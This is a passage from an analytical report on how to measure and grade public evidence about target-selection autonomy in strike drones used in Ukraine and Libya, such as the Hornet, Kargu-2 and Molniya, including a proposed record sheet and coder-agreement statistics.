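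Investigators may also lose access to the best evidence. If Russia starts to encrypt the computers, a wreck will still show whether the drone had an antenna and how large its battery was, but not which objects it was allowed to attack.

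## What videos, sales claims and official statements reveal

Few outsiders can examine a wreck, but anyone can watch combat videos and read brochures and interviews. These sources reveal a lot about the Hornet, for example, a cheap American fixed-wing strike drone that Ukrainian units use to hunt supply trucks far behind the Russian front. Its maker is Perennial Autonomy, the Eric Schmidt venture that also builds the Bumblebee. Shumlianskyi (2026) notes in *American Hornet*, an article for Militarnyi, that the company doesn't publish even general specifications, although Ukraine has used the drone since spring 2025. Most of the public information therefore comes from people who fly the Hornet, defend against it or watch its videos.

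### What geolocation measures

France 24's Observers team, which checks online footage, analysed 13 videos of drone strikes posted by Ukrainian units. All the drones appeared to be Hornets. Nine of the strikes took place more than 80 kilometres from the front line, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), the team's article as republished by Modern Ghana.

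To geolocate a video, an analyst picks out fixed features such as junctions, bridges and chimneys, then looks for the same arrangement in satellite images. The arrangement matters because many places have a petrol station, but perhaps only one has a petrol station between a curved bridge and three chimneys. The analyst then measures the distance from that place to the front, using a map for the day of the strike. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) used geolocation to trace a Turkish anti-aircraft gun. It matched pictures of the gun on a lorry to the gates of Tripoli's port, and a fuel delivery note placed a suspected ship there on the day the pictures appeared.

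Readers can repeat such work only if the analyst publishes the location correctly. For a Hornet flight over Mariupol on 8 May 2026, the republished article prints the latitude twice and gives no longitude, so the coordinates don't identify a place.

The distance to the front measures reach and gives a minimum flight time, because crews launch from their own side of the line. At the Hornet's cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, 80 kilometres takes 40 to 48 minutes. But the distance doesn't measure the authorised area. An operator may have picked the truck that the drone hit 100 kilometres behind the front, in which case the area is zero. Another drone might strike only 5 kilometres behind the front after its software had searched a whole town. An outline around all 13 impact points wouldn't measure the area either, because it would show where several units had operated over time rather than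 where any one drone could choose a target.

In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman (2026) that commanders divide the roads into sections, assign each unit a section and send drones there in "hunting mode". A section 20 kilometres long and 100 metres wide (both invented figures) would cover 2 square kilometres. That would be an authorised area only if the software could choose a truck there without human approval; otherwise it is just the area where the unit operates.

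Nine out of 13 is 69%, but the sample is too small to draw firm conclusions about Hornet strikes in general. Even if the videos were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 91%. They probably aren't, because a unit has more reason to post a strike near Mariupol than one just behind the front.

The drones used in the deep strikes may also differ from the version the company sells. The Azov officer says the basic Hornet has a maximum range of 50 kilometres and that units modify their drones to fly farther. If so, all nine deeper strikes involved modified drones. Shumlianskyi gives Russian range estimates of 130 to 145 kilometres but notes strikes up to 160 kilometres behind the front.

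### Five to fifteen seconds

Shumlianskyi relied on Russian analyses of debris and on media reports, so as not to tell Russia anything new. According to the article, the Hornet's cameras allow it to acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres on average, and its speed can reach 200 km/h in a dive. Dividing distance by speed gives these times to a stationary truck:

| Distance at acquisition | At 100 km/h | At 120 km/h | At 200 km/h |
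|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 s | 9 s | 5 s |
| 500 m | 18 s | 15 s | 9 s |

If the operator gives the last command when the drone acquires the truck, hands-off time is roughly 5 to 15 seconds, or up to 18 if the drone stays at its lowest cruising speed. The drone speeds up as it dives, so the most likely values are in the middle of that range. At an average of 160 km/h, the last 500 metres take 11 seconds, or 18 if the truck is driving away at 60 km/h.

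A Hornet may thus fly for over an hour and still have about the same hands-off time as a short-range FPV drone with a homing module, because the flight out doesn't count if the operator gives a command at the end of it. But if the software picks the truck after the link has failed, the last command may have come many minutes earlier, and the estimate no longer applies.

Debris from a drone is better evidence of its speed and the distances it covers than of how its software makes decisions. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces took apart a captured Hornet but did not have the software that makes it work.

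### Who chooses the truck?

Shumlianskyi describes an operator who sees on-screen prompts about the types of target the software has found and then decides which to attack. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the France 24 team that once the Hornet is over Russian-held territory, it can select its target independently and recognise a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to the pilot. He added that the precise role of AI remained unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on how the drone is piloted, and the Ukrainian army didn't answer the team's questions.

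Both descriptions can be true if Barros was describing what the drone can do and Shumlianskyi how crews normally use it. The Azov officer's interview supports this reading. The officer told Altman that the AI on Hornets and similar drones can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator, but that the unit's policy leaves the decision exclusively to the operator. Earlier in the same answer, however, the officer said that a person "usually" takes the final decision. That wording leaves room for exceptions, so it is unclear whether the unit has ever used the automatic mode.

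The best evidence of actual use comes from Okunev (2026), a journalist who spent several days with a Hornet crew from the Omega special forces. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev describes an operator who issues a "confirm" command and places a cursor over a vehicle. The drone then locks on and steers itself to impact, which is terminal homing. Yet the unit's deputy commander for uncrewed systems told Okunev that the Hornet handles detection, guidance and impact in "fully automated modes". Someone who read only that remark could easily conclude that the operator had nothing to do.

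In September 2026 Rozouvan reported for Janes in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine had used that many in three months, or about 110 a day. The number comes from an unnamed defence source, who added that most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". That phrase could describe any of these arrangements:

| What the AI does | Unsupervised time | Authorised area | Search duration | Target classes |
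|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the route, and a pilot flies the dive | Close to zero while the link holds | Zero | Zero | None |
| Flies the dive after an operator confirms one truck | From close to zero to about 15 seconds | Zero | Zero | None |
| Chooses a truck unless an operator objects | Close to zero while the link holds | Up to a whole road section | Up to the whole patrol | Everything on the permitted list |
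| Chooses a truck without a link | From the loss of the link to impact, possibly over an hour | Up to a whole road section | Up to the whole patrol | Everything on the permitted list |

"AI-guided" therefore doesn't establish any of the four measures. The word "targeting" makes the first row less likely, but it could mean that the software suggests targets, locks onto them or chooses them. "Most" of 10,000 means more than 5,000 strikes. The source's statement is consistent with the software choosing the target in 1% of those strikes, which is at least 50 in three months, or in all of them.

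Rozouvan quotes a Russian security source who told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones fly autonomously along pre-programmed routes. Following such a route does not by itself involve choosing a target.

The location of the strikes is also unclear. Rozouvan writes that the 10,000 drones struck targets "inside Russia", but the best-known videos show Hornets around Donetsk and Mariupol, in occupied Ukraine. The count may include strikes in both areas or in only one.

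### What a strike video can show

Most published strike videos come from the attacking drone's own camera. A box that stays on a moving truck shows that software was tracking it. If the video is uncut and runs at its original speed, a viewer can also time the attack by counting frames. At 30 frames per second, 300 frames between the lock and the end of the picture last 10 seconds. But the first box may only mark a suggested target. If the operator confirms it 4 seconds later, hands-off time is 6 seconds rather than 10.

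A picture that freezes or turns to noise suggests that the drone lost its video link. Commands and video can travel on separate channels, so the operator may still have been able to call off the attack, though without seeing what the drone was about to hit. For the same reason, a clear picture until impact shows that video was arriving but not that commands were getting through.

A video also doesn't show whether a human confirmed the target. In the Hornet videos, the drone finds a truck and a red square appears around it. The square could look the same whether the software chose the truck or an operator clicked on it. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn as saying that another drone, the Kargu-2, looks exactly the same whether it is used autonomously or manually. An uncut recording of the operator's screen and commands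 would be much better evidence.

The permitted target classes are just as hard to determine. Shumlianskyi reports that some Hornets changed target and attacked infantry, and takes this as a sign that the teams sent to shoot the drones down may be on the priority list. The switch would show that the drone's target classes include people only if the software made it, rather than an operator. Even a hundred videos of strikes on trucks wouldn't show that people are excluded, since the drones may not have encountered anyone on foot.

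Even the type of drone is sometimes inferred from video. Euromaidan Press' *Donetsk was Russia’s safe rear. Now AI drones hunt its supply trucks* (2026) identifies the drones in Azov's videos as Hornets by their distinctive operator displays. Militarnyi's *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones* (2026) notes a similar display but says only that it suggests comparable systems. Azov's officer said the unit flies other fixed-wing drones, including one called Darts, on the same missions.

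Headlines can claim more than a video shows. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* reports on a social media video of a drone with automated targeting hitting military trucks. The "on its own" in the title may be correct, but the video can't establish it.

Published videos also over-represent successes. Suppose a unit flies 100 attacks. In 80 the video link lasts to the end, the other 20 have no link, and half of each group hit. The crew has footage of 40 hits and posts 20 of them. Viewers then see 20 hits, no misses and no flights without a link, although half of the attacks missed and a fifth of the drones could not be recalled. The flights with the most machine authority are the least likely to appear, unless a second drone films them, which Azov's officer says has happened. Units are also unlikely to post a strike on a civilian bus. The other side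 collects evidence such as the misses that Shumlianskyi describes, some of which happened because the automatic lock-on failed to allow for small obstacles.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 news outlets around the world reported what might have been the first attack on people by an autonomous drone. Their source was two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored an arms embargo. The paragraphs are about an offensive that Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, began in March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces.

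The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, as an example of the autonomous systems, and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" even without a data link to an operator.

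The word "or" means the sentence doesn't show which weapon carried out any particular attack. "Programmed to attack" without a link describes a setting, and the drones may have had a working link anyway. The Panel doesn't describe any individual Kargu-2 flight or say which objects the drone's software could attack. It also says it identified the Kargu-2's transfer to Libya on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The drones could have arrived earlier, but the later identification date makes the exact date of any attack uncertain.

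The Panel lists its sources for the section containing these paragraphs together, including confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, think-tank papers and social media, so readers can't tell which of them supports the claim about programming. By contrast, the Panel documented some arms shipments with tracking data, photographs and crew testimony. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the Panel worked mostly at a distance because of the war and the pandemic. The article argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could say that they flew fully autonomously.

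The story spread nearly three months after the report came out. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed". Trimble's Aviation Week headline was "UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode", but the article said only that a drone "may have" done so. A Business Insider headline went further, describing a "rogue" drone that hunted down a human without instructions, though nothing in the Panel's wording suggests that a drone disobeyed anyone.

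The more sceptical coverage also contained mistakes. The Verge article that Rešlová reprints says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the Panel's text, the sentence about casualties appears to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems mentioned in the sentence before it. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) rightly notes that the Panel doesn't say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

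STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the Kargu-2's operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. EurAsian Times (2021), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that he limited the drone's autonomy to navigation and to telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. If that is right, the Kargu-2 can recognize people but has no target classes.

Turkish officials also denied an autonomous attack, but their accounts differ on whether the technology is ready and who controls navigation. Güleryüz said of autonomous technologies that "we are not there yet". İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that fielding such a capability was technologically possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He also said that humans control the navigation to the target. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor for *Turkish drone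 sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) that the Kargu-2s in Libya had flown to their target areas autonomously and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. They also confirmed that the drones had been used in Libya on multiple occasions.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya | The Panel records the transfer, and Turkish military sources confirm their use |
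| They attacked convoys or retreating troops | The Panel names them among several weapons that may have done so |
| Their settings allowed an attack without a link | The Panel asserts it but publishes no settings or software |
| Software chose a target on an actual flight | No description of such a flight |
| Such an attack killed someone | No identified victim |

None of the four measures has a reliable value for Libya, though the drone's specifications may limit what could have happened. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), which reproduces STM's sales text, gives an endurance of 30 minutes and a top speed of 72 km/h. A Kargu-2 that flew 5 kilometres to its target area would take at least 4 minutes and could then search for at most 26. The text also gives a range of 5 kilometres, but STM later labelled a similar figure "communication range". A drone that needs no link could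 fly beyond that range, so the figure doesn't limit the search area.

### Who gains from which story

Two STM texts illustrate the change of tone that Bode and Watts noticed after the Libya report. In its November 2020 sales text, STM promised an "Autonomous and Precise Hit". In a later brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, it stated that the operator fully performs the strike. STM may have changed the software by then, but the new wording is not evidence of that, because the company's audience had also changed. A maker wants to sell armies a drone that keeps working under jamming, but also to assure governments and the public that a human is in charge.

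STM still describes the Kargu as both autonomous and operator-controlled, sometimes in the same document. The later brochure also offers a Kargu-compatible radio seeker with an "Automatic Target Selection Capability". In a press release, STM (2025) quotes Güleryüz calling the Kargu with this seeker "fully autonomous" and then describing a test in which it dived onto an FPV pilot's position "under operator control". If the operator approved that attack, the search duration and authorised area in the test were zero, regardless of what the seeker can do in another mode.

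Perennial Autonomy has said less, although it too has a lot to gain. The US military awarded it a $500 million contract for strike, surveillance and interceptor drones in May 2026, according to Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*. The company's refusal to comment isn't evidence for either account of who chooses the truck.

Armies have reasons to exaggerate too, because a drone that hunts by itself frightens truck drivers and impresses donors. The Omega commander told Okunev that both sides inflate their successes. But an army also has to answer for unlawful attacks, so it has good reason to stress that a person makes every decision. Armies also withhold information for secrecy. Azov's officer refused to name some of the unit's drones until Russia had captured one, so a statement may omit a detail only because the enemy doesn't know it yet.

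The Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin has described the Hornet in two different ways. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said the Americans had handed the choice of target entirely to program code, which might hit a bus full of children. In October, Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) presented his remarks as debunking the myth of the drone's "smart AI". This time he said the drone flies a preset distance, turns along a road and looks for types of object listed in a database.

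The two descriptions are compatible, even though the first makes the Hornet seem reckless and the second makes it seem primitive, because a simple program can choose a target. If the drone needs no approval, Kuzyakin's October account implies that its authorised area is a road corridor and that it has a list of target classes. That would be a lot of machine authority for a drone without "smart AI".

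Other Russians have reason to make the Hornet look formidable. According to Modern Ghana, volunteers who train Russian drone operators wrote a 100-page report on a captured Hornet and used it to criticise the designers of Russian jammers. A Russian Telegram channel credits the drone with a success rate above 80%. Such praise strengthens the case for better Russian defences, so it isn't necessarily a reluctant admission.

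These motives can lead sources to overstate or understate autonomy, so readers can't correct for them by always assuming more autonomy than the maker admits or less than the enemy alleges. An Azov officer and a Russian designer, who have opposing interests, both describe a Hornet that can pick a truck without an operator, which makes that capability fairly credible. Only Ukrainian soldiers and a journalist who accompanied a crew have described who chooses the target in practice, and they say a human does. There is no public account of who chose the target on thousands of other Hornet flights.

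## Recording the measures across drone generations

Finding out whether machine authority is growing requires comparing drones known from different kinds of evidence. A journalist watched a Hornet, investigators took apart a V2U, and outsiders know the Harpy mostly from brochures. A record sheet makes these drones comparable, provided that readers can still see how much weaker some of the evidence is.

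### What one entry covers

Each entry describes one version of a drone in one operating mode at one date. The mid-2025 version of the V2U, for example, needs two entries, because operators could fly it themselves or, reportedly, let it search alone.

The date matters because software changes faster than hardware. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako points out that armed forces write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it throughout its service life, although an update a week after delivery could greatly expand what it can do. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers use open-source vision software to create and deploy autonomous functions quickly. Anyone who learns of such an update should open a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

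| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Drone | Version and operating mode, such as "V2U without modem, searching by itself" |
| Dates | When the drone flew, and when the evidence became public |
| Kind of value | Capability, permission or use |
| Each of the four measures | Lower bound, upper bound, source and evidence grade |
| Calling off the attack | Whether a human can do it, over what link and until when |
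| Circumstances | Kind of ground, age of the crew's information, number of drones flying together |

The record includes the number of drones because a group may share a search. Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, told Espreso that V2Us fly in groups of seven or eight and watch each other. If one disappears, the rest start evasive manoeuvres.

### Bounds and blanks

An unknown value should never be entered in the sheet as zero. Suppose one drone has a search duration of zero, another searches for 10 minutes, and a third's duration is unknown. Entering the unknown as zero gives an average of 3.3 minutes, but if the third drone's battery lasts an hour, the true average could be anywhere from 3.3 to 23.3 minutes. A zero needs a source like any other number, such as a witness who saw the operator choose the target.

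When an entry gives a range of values, it should make clear whether the value differs between flights or is uncertain. The unsupervised time of a homing drone varies from flight to flight because it depends on when the link fails. The Molniya's authorised area is given as a range because outsiders can only guess the boundary Russia chose.

When the ranges reflect uncertainty, one value is definitely higher than another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. A search of 5 to 20 minutes could be shorter or longer than one of 10 to 15 minutes.

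### Four evidence grades

A value is graded *claimed* if somebody has stated it without publishing anything outsiders can check. Litnarovych, in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*, reports such a claim by Russian military sources. An analyst could use that report to enter "person" as a target class, but only with the grade *claimed*.

A *tested* value comes from a trial with stated conditions. In the September 2026 trials that LB.ua describes, drones had to acquire a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away. *Found in wreckage* covers what investigators observe on a recovered drone, such as a missing modem. *Documented in use* requires evidence from an actual attack, such as the account of the journalist who watched a Hornet operator place a cursor over a vehicle.

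The grades describe kinds of evidence and aren't strictly ranked. A wreck can show that a drone had no antenna more reliably than a combat video can, but a test is better evidence of its software's lock-on range. Each grade applies to one value, so a single drone can have several grades. A calculated value takes the grade of its weakest input. If the person filling in the sheet guessed any input, the result should be marked "assumed", which ranks below all four grades.

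Without grades, a weak claim can quickly come to be treated as fact. One chief executive is the only source for the quadcopter test near Bakhmut, and Kyiv has never confirmed it. Yet the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat.

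### Would two people enter the same thing?

Two people should fill in the sheet separately from the same sources and then compare their answers. This is called double coding. The share of answers that match overstates how well they agree, because some answers would match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

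Suppose two coders judge whether the software on each of 100 drones can choose a target, and each answers yes for half of them. If they answered at random, both would say yes 25% of the time and both no 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. If they actually agree on 80 drones, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one answer is rare. If each coder answers yes for only 10 of the 100 drones, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement on 86 drones gives a kappa of 0.22, although the coders agree more often than before. This case is more realistic because most strike drones still have no target classes.

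Coders using different sources could record the Bakhmut test differently. Futurism writes that the drone was designed to loiter around a perimeter for roughly 10 minutes and then switch to "terminator mode". In other accounts, the drone spends those 10 minutes flying to the area. A coder relying on Futurism might enter a search duration of 10 minutes, while one relying on the other accounts would leave the field blank. Leaving it blank is correct, because even in Futurism's version the drone starts choosing targets only after the 10 minutes.

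Kappa doesn't detect errors that both coders make, such as copying the same wrong number. With only ten entries, one changed answer moves kappa from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8, if chance agreement stays at 0.5. Basic kappa also treats every answer as a category, so for numerical bounds it is simpler to count how often the two coders' ranges overlap.

### What SIPRI recorded in 2017

The closest existing model is a SIPRI dataset that Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In April 2017 it covered 381 military systems from 12 countries, of which 175 were armed, 195 unarmed and 11 unclear. It recorded each system's type, purpose, maker, country, users and development status. It also recorded which functions the system could perform autonomously in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring its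 own condition.

Boulanin and Verbruggen found at least 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. These range from systems that track an object to ones that attack it, so the count is a poor guide to how many could choose a target. They tried to find three independent sources for each system but often couldn't verify the details, and they graded reliability with a colour code. In their printed tables, one asterisk marks conflicting information and two mark a lack of sources.

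They left out guided munitions, which would have needed a study of their own, and loitering weapons that can fly for no more than about half an hour. These rules made sense in 2017 but would exclude many of the drones now flying in Ukraine, probably including the Bakhmut quadcopters.

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that humans decide in advance how long a loitering weapon may loiter, where, and what categories of target it may attack. These limits are close to three of the four measures. But of the three, their table of nine loitering weapons with autonomous attack modes has a column only for loitering time, and it lists how long the hardware can loiter. Each weapon has a single row, so Harop is listed at 360 minutes even though its search duration is zero when an operator picks the target. Watts and Bode later recorded variants and the operator's role for 24 loitering munitions, but they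 used similar open sources.

The table helps explain why Harpy's published endurance ranges from 2.5 to 9 hours. It lists 120 minutes of loitering for the original Harpy, which existed by 1994, and 540 minutes for Harpy NG, completed in 2016. Two hours of loitering plus half an hour of flying out would explain the 2.5-hour figure.

### Eleven entries

The table below records the drones from earlier sections in this form. Letters show the kind of evidence behind the weakest input: D for documented in use, W for found in wreckage, C for claimed and A for assumed. "Unknown" means that software may choose the target but nobody has published the value.

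| Entry | Can a human call it off? | Unsupervised time | Authorised area | Search duration | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, operator flying, 2022–26 (use) | Yes, almost until impact | Close to zero, D | Zero, D | Zero, D | None, D |
| TFL-1 homing, July 2025 (capability) | While the link holds | Up to 30 s, A | Zero, C | Zero, C | None, C |
| TFL-1 homing, July 2026 (capability) | While the link holds | Up to 60 s, A | Zero, C | Zero, C | None, C |
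| Hornet, operator confirms a truck, 2026 (use) | While the link holds | Up to 18 s, C | Zero, D | Zero, D | None, D |
| Hornet, automatic mode without a link, 2026 (capability) | No | Possibly over 1 h, C | Unknown | Unknown | At least trucks and armoured vehicles, C |
| V2U, operator flying, mid-2025 (capability) | While the link holds | Close to zero while the link holds, W | Zero, W | Zero, W | None, W |
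| V2U without modem, late 2025 (capability) | No | Up to 1 h, W | Unknown | Less than 1 h, W | Unknown |
| AI-equipped Molniya, July 2026 (permission) | No | 7–45 min, A | 0.008–0.79 km², A | 2–23 s, A | One or two, at petrol stations, W |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2023 or 2024 (use) | No | 10–25 min, A | Unknown | Up to 15 min, A | Anything they found, C |
| Harpy, by 1994 (capability) | No | Up to 2.5 h, C | Unknown | Up to 1.5–2 h, C | Radars, C |
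| Harpy NG, autonomous mode, 2016 (capability) | No | Up to 9 h, C | Unknown | Up to 8–9 h, C | Radars, C |

The upper bound on the Molniya's unsupervised time is 45 minutes, compared with the 30 minutes estimated for the Zaporizhzhia strike. This assumes that the drone flies at 80 km/h for 60 kilometres, the top of the 50 to 60 kilometre range Beskrestnov gives in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026).

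No value in the table has the grade "tested". The September 2026 trials come closest, but they give no unsupervised time.

### Which measures rose

Unsupervised time has clearly risen among the cheap drones in Ukraine. The maximum for TFL-1 doubled in a year, from about 30 to 60 seconds, but the gap between homing drones and drones without a link is much larger. The shortest estimate for the AI-equipped Molniya, 7 minutes, is seven times the longest for TFL-1. A higher assumed speed would not close this gap, since even at 200 km/h the Molniya would take over 4 minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front to Zaporizhzhia. The V2U alone would also show the rise. Both drones' unsupervised times are still far shorter than Harpy's, so times this long are new only for cheap mass-produced drones.

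Search duration shows no such rise if the comparison starts in 1994. The maximum grew more than fourfold between the two Harpys, but none of the later, cheaper drones with a known value matches even the original Harpy. If the comparison starts in 2022, search duration has increased, from zero for FPV drones to a few seconds for the Molniya.

The table supports almost no conclusions about authorised area. Software chooses the target in six entries, but five of those have no known area and the sixth has one only because of an assumed radius. The area has risen from zero to above zero, but the table gives no reason to think it has kept growing.

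The kinds of targets have changed more than the breadth of the target classes. Radars, trucks and propane tanks are all at level 2 of the tree of target classes, but trucks and propane tanks have ordinary civilian uses, while a radar that matches Harpy's library of hostile air defences does not. The Bakhmut test is the only entry broader than level 2 and the only one in which a drone was clearly permitted to choose people as targets. That entry relies on one chief executive's account. The V2U's target classes are unknown and might include people. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, but operators may have picked those stations.

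### June 2025 as a checkpoint

The table can be checked against an ISW assessment from June 2025, which concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could follow a target but still relied on humans to tell targets apart. ISW also described a drone that matches the V2U and reportedly selected targets by itself, but Russia was still flying it in test configurations. Drones that chose their own targets seem to have existed by then, but they were far from common.

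Homing has since improved. In May 2025, according to ISW, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres and that drones had trouble homing on moving ones. Sixteen months later, most of the products in the defence ministry's trials recognised targets at that distance and homed on moving ones. These drones were larger than many FPV drones, but the improvement looks real.

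Evidence on scale is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported the mass use of AI-equipped Molniyas on 3 July. NV reported a few days later that they had appeared on all fronts. Kurs' *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* describes the technology as a serial product. All three quote Beskrestnov, who knows the subject well and has examined many Russian drones, but articles based on one man's statements count as one source. By SIPRI's standard, an analyst would look for two more sources.

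Beskrestnov also told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. This number seems to include every kind of Molniya, and nobody has published what share of them had the AI equipment. If 1% had it, that would be 300 a month, and if 20% had it, 6,000.

There is also evidence against rapid change. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts. Kateryna Stepanenko of ISW said that automatic decision-making was "still missing", and a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described only separate functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. An officer said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. The article seems to date from before the summer of 2026, so it doesn't contradict the later reports about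 the Molniya, but it makes widespread self-targeting in early 2026 less likely.

### Following one drone through its versions

Comparing versions of one drone avoids comparing designs as different as a quadcopter and a Harpy. Russia's Lancet has only one clear change to record, the addition of machine vision. ISW dates this to the second half of 2023, but Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* finds no real confirmation from that year beyond promotional videos and Russian media. Reports of faulty lock-ons followed within months. If the feature worked as described, unsupervised time could rise by some seconds while the other measures stayed at zero.

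The Shahed's history is more confusing. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deploys AI-equipped Shahed drones with radio control for precision strikes*, from June 2025, Beskrestnov describes Shaheds with an AI platform, a camera and radio control. A month later, Kasapoglu (2025), in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, also mentioned a variant with Western AI technology. Yet in September 2026, Gwara Media quoted Beskrestnov as saying it was only a matter of time before Shaheds used AI to identify targets. These statements are consistent if the 2025 software helped with navigation or homing but didn't choose targets. Frontliner, however, writes that the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, detects and strikes targets on its own. Geran is the Russian name for the Shahed series, so this claim conflicts with Beskrestnov's 2026 statement, and an analyst should record both as claimed.

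The June 2025 upgrade may have reduced the Shahed's unsupervised time. A basic Shahed flies to stored coordinates with no link, so nobody can recall it. A version with radio control could have an unsupervised time near zero while the link holds, even though the press calls it the AI version.

The Molniya is the best-documented family because Ukrainian observers have reported so many changes to it.

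| First reported | Change | Unsupervised time | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Fibre-optic cable | Close to zero | Operator |
| October 2025 | Automatic tracking of a locked target | Seconds, if the link fails in the dive | Operator |
| December 2025 | Satellite link (Molniya-2R) | Close to zero while the link holds | Operator |
| February 2026 | Modem that joins a network of drones | Close to zero while the link holds | Presumably operator |
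| May to July 2026 | AI computer and no antenna | 7–45 minutes | Software, near a site that people chose |

ISW reported that the cable version was in use by late September 2025, and Russian bloggers claimed ranges of 20 and 40 kilometres. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking* quotes Beskrestnov explaining that tracking helps when the radio link disappears near the ground. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia starts installing Starlink on Molniya* describes a version with a satellite terminal that carries both video and control commands. This version seems to be mainly for reconnaissance. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Molniya drones now seen carrying same equipment as Shahed drones* reports that the network modem is part of an effort to connect different types of drone in a single control network.

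All five changes address radio link failure, but three of them do so by improving the link, which keeps the operator in control. Unsupervised time rose and fell over ten months before it jumped. The versions also coexist, so the newest Molniya is not necessarily the typical one. CSIS describes how civilian engineers and volunteers in Russia experiment first and the state then pays to mass-produce whatever works in battle, so several solutions can compete at once.

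Tracking only the airframe can also miss how machine authority spreads between drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Arms Trends in Ukraine*, reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found the V2U's AI components in another drone that struck Kyiv, and that the technology isn't tied to one model. Beskrestnov thinks the Molniya's system looks very similar to the V2U's. If it is the same system, it went from the V2U in February 2025 to the Kyiv drone by April 2026 and the Molniya by that summer. A sheet organised only by drone name would show three unrelated events, so each entry should also name the computer and software where investigators have identified them.

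### What would count against widening

The claim to test is that strike drones used in Ukraine have gained machine authority since 2022. It would be wrong if later versions of the same drones scored no higher than earlier ones on any measure. It would also fail, at least as a claim about normal use, if self-targeting versions remained a tiny or shrinking share of flights. Something like this has happened before. ISW reports that both sides had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones, which keep the operator in control to the end. Finding cables or antennas on most of the Molniyas recovered in 2027 would be good evidence of another reversal.

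The rise in unsupervised time remains when any one entry is removed, but the claim that drones now choose people as targets depends on a single entry. Removing one source at a time is a stricter check. Without Ukrainian officials and advisers, there would be hardly any evidence that the V2U or the Molniya chooses its own targets.

Examining more wrecks can also create a false trend. Suppose 2% of drones of one type can choose targets in both 2025 and 2026, but investigators open 50 wrecks in the first year and 500 in the second. They should expect to find about one such drone in 2025 and about ten in 2026. The sheet should therefore record how many wrecks the investigators examined, including those where they found nothing. Secrecy can have the opposite effect. If Russia encrypted its drones' computers, new entries for target classes would stop, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the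 software had stopped choosing targets.

### The first documented use is not the first use

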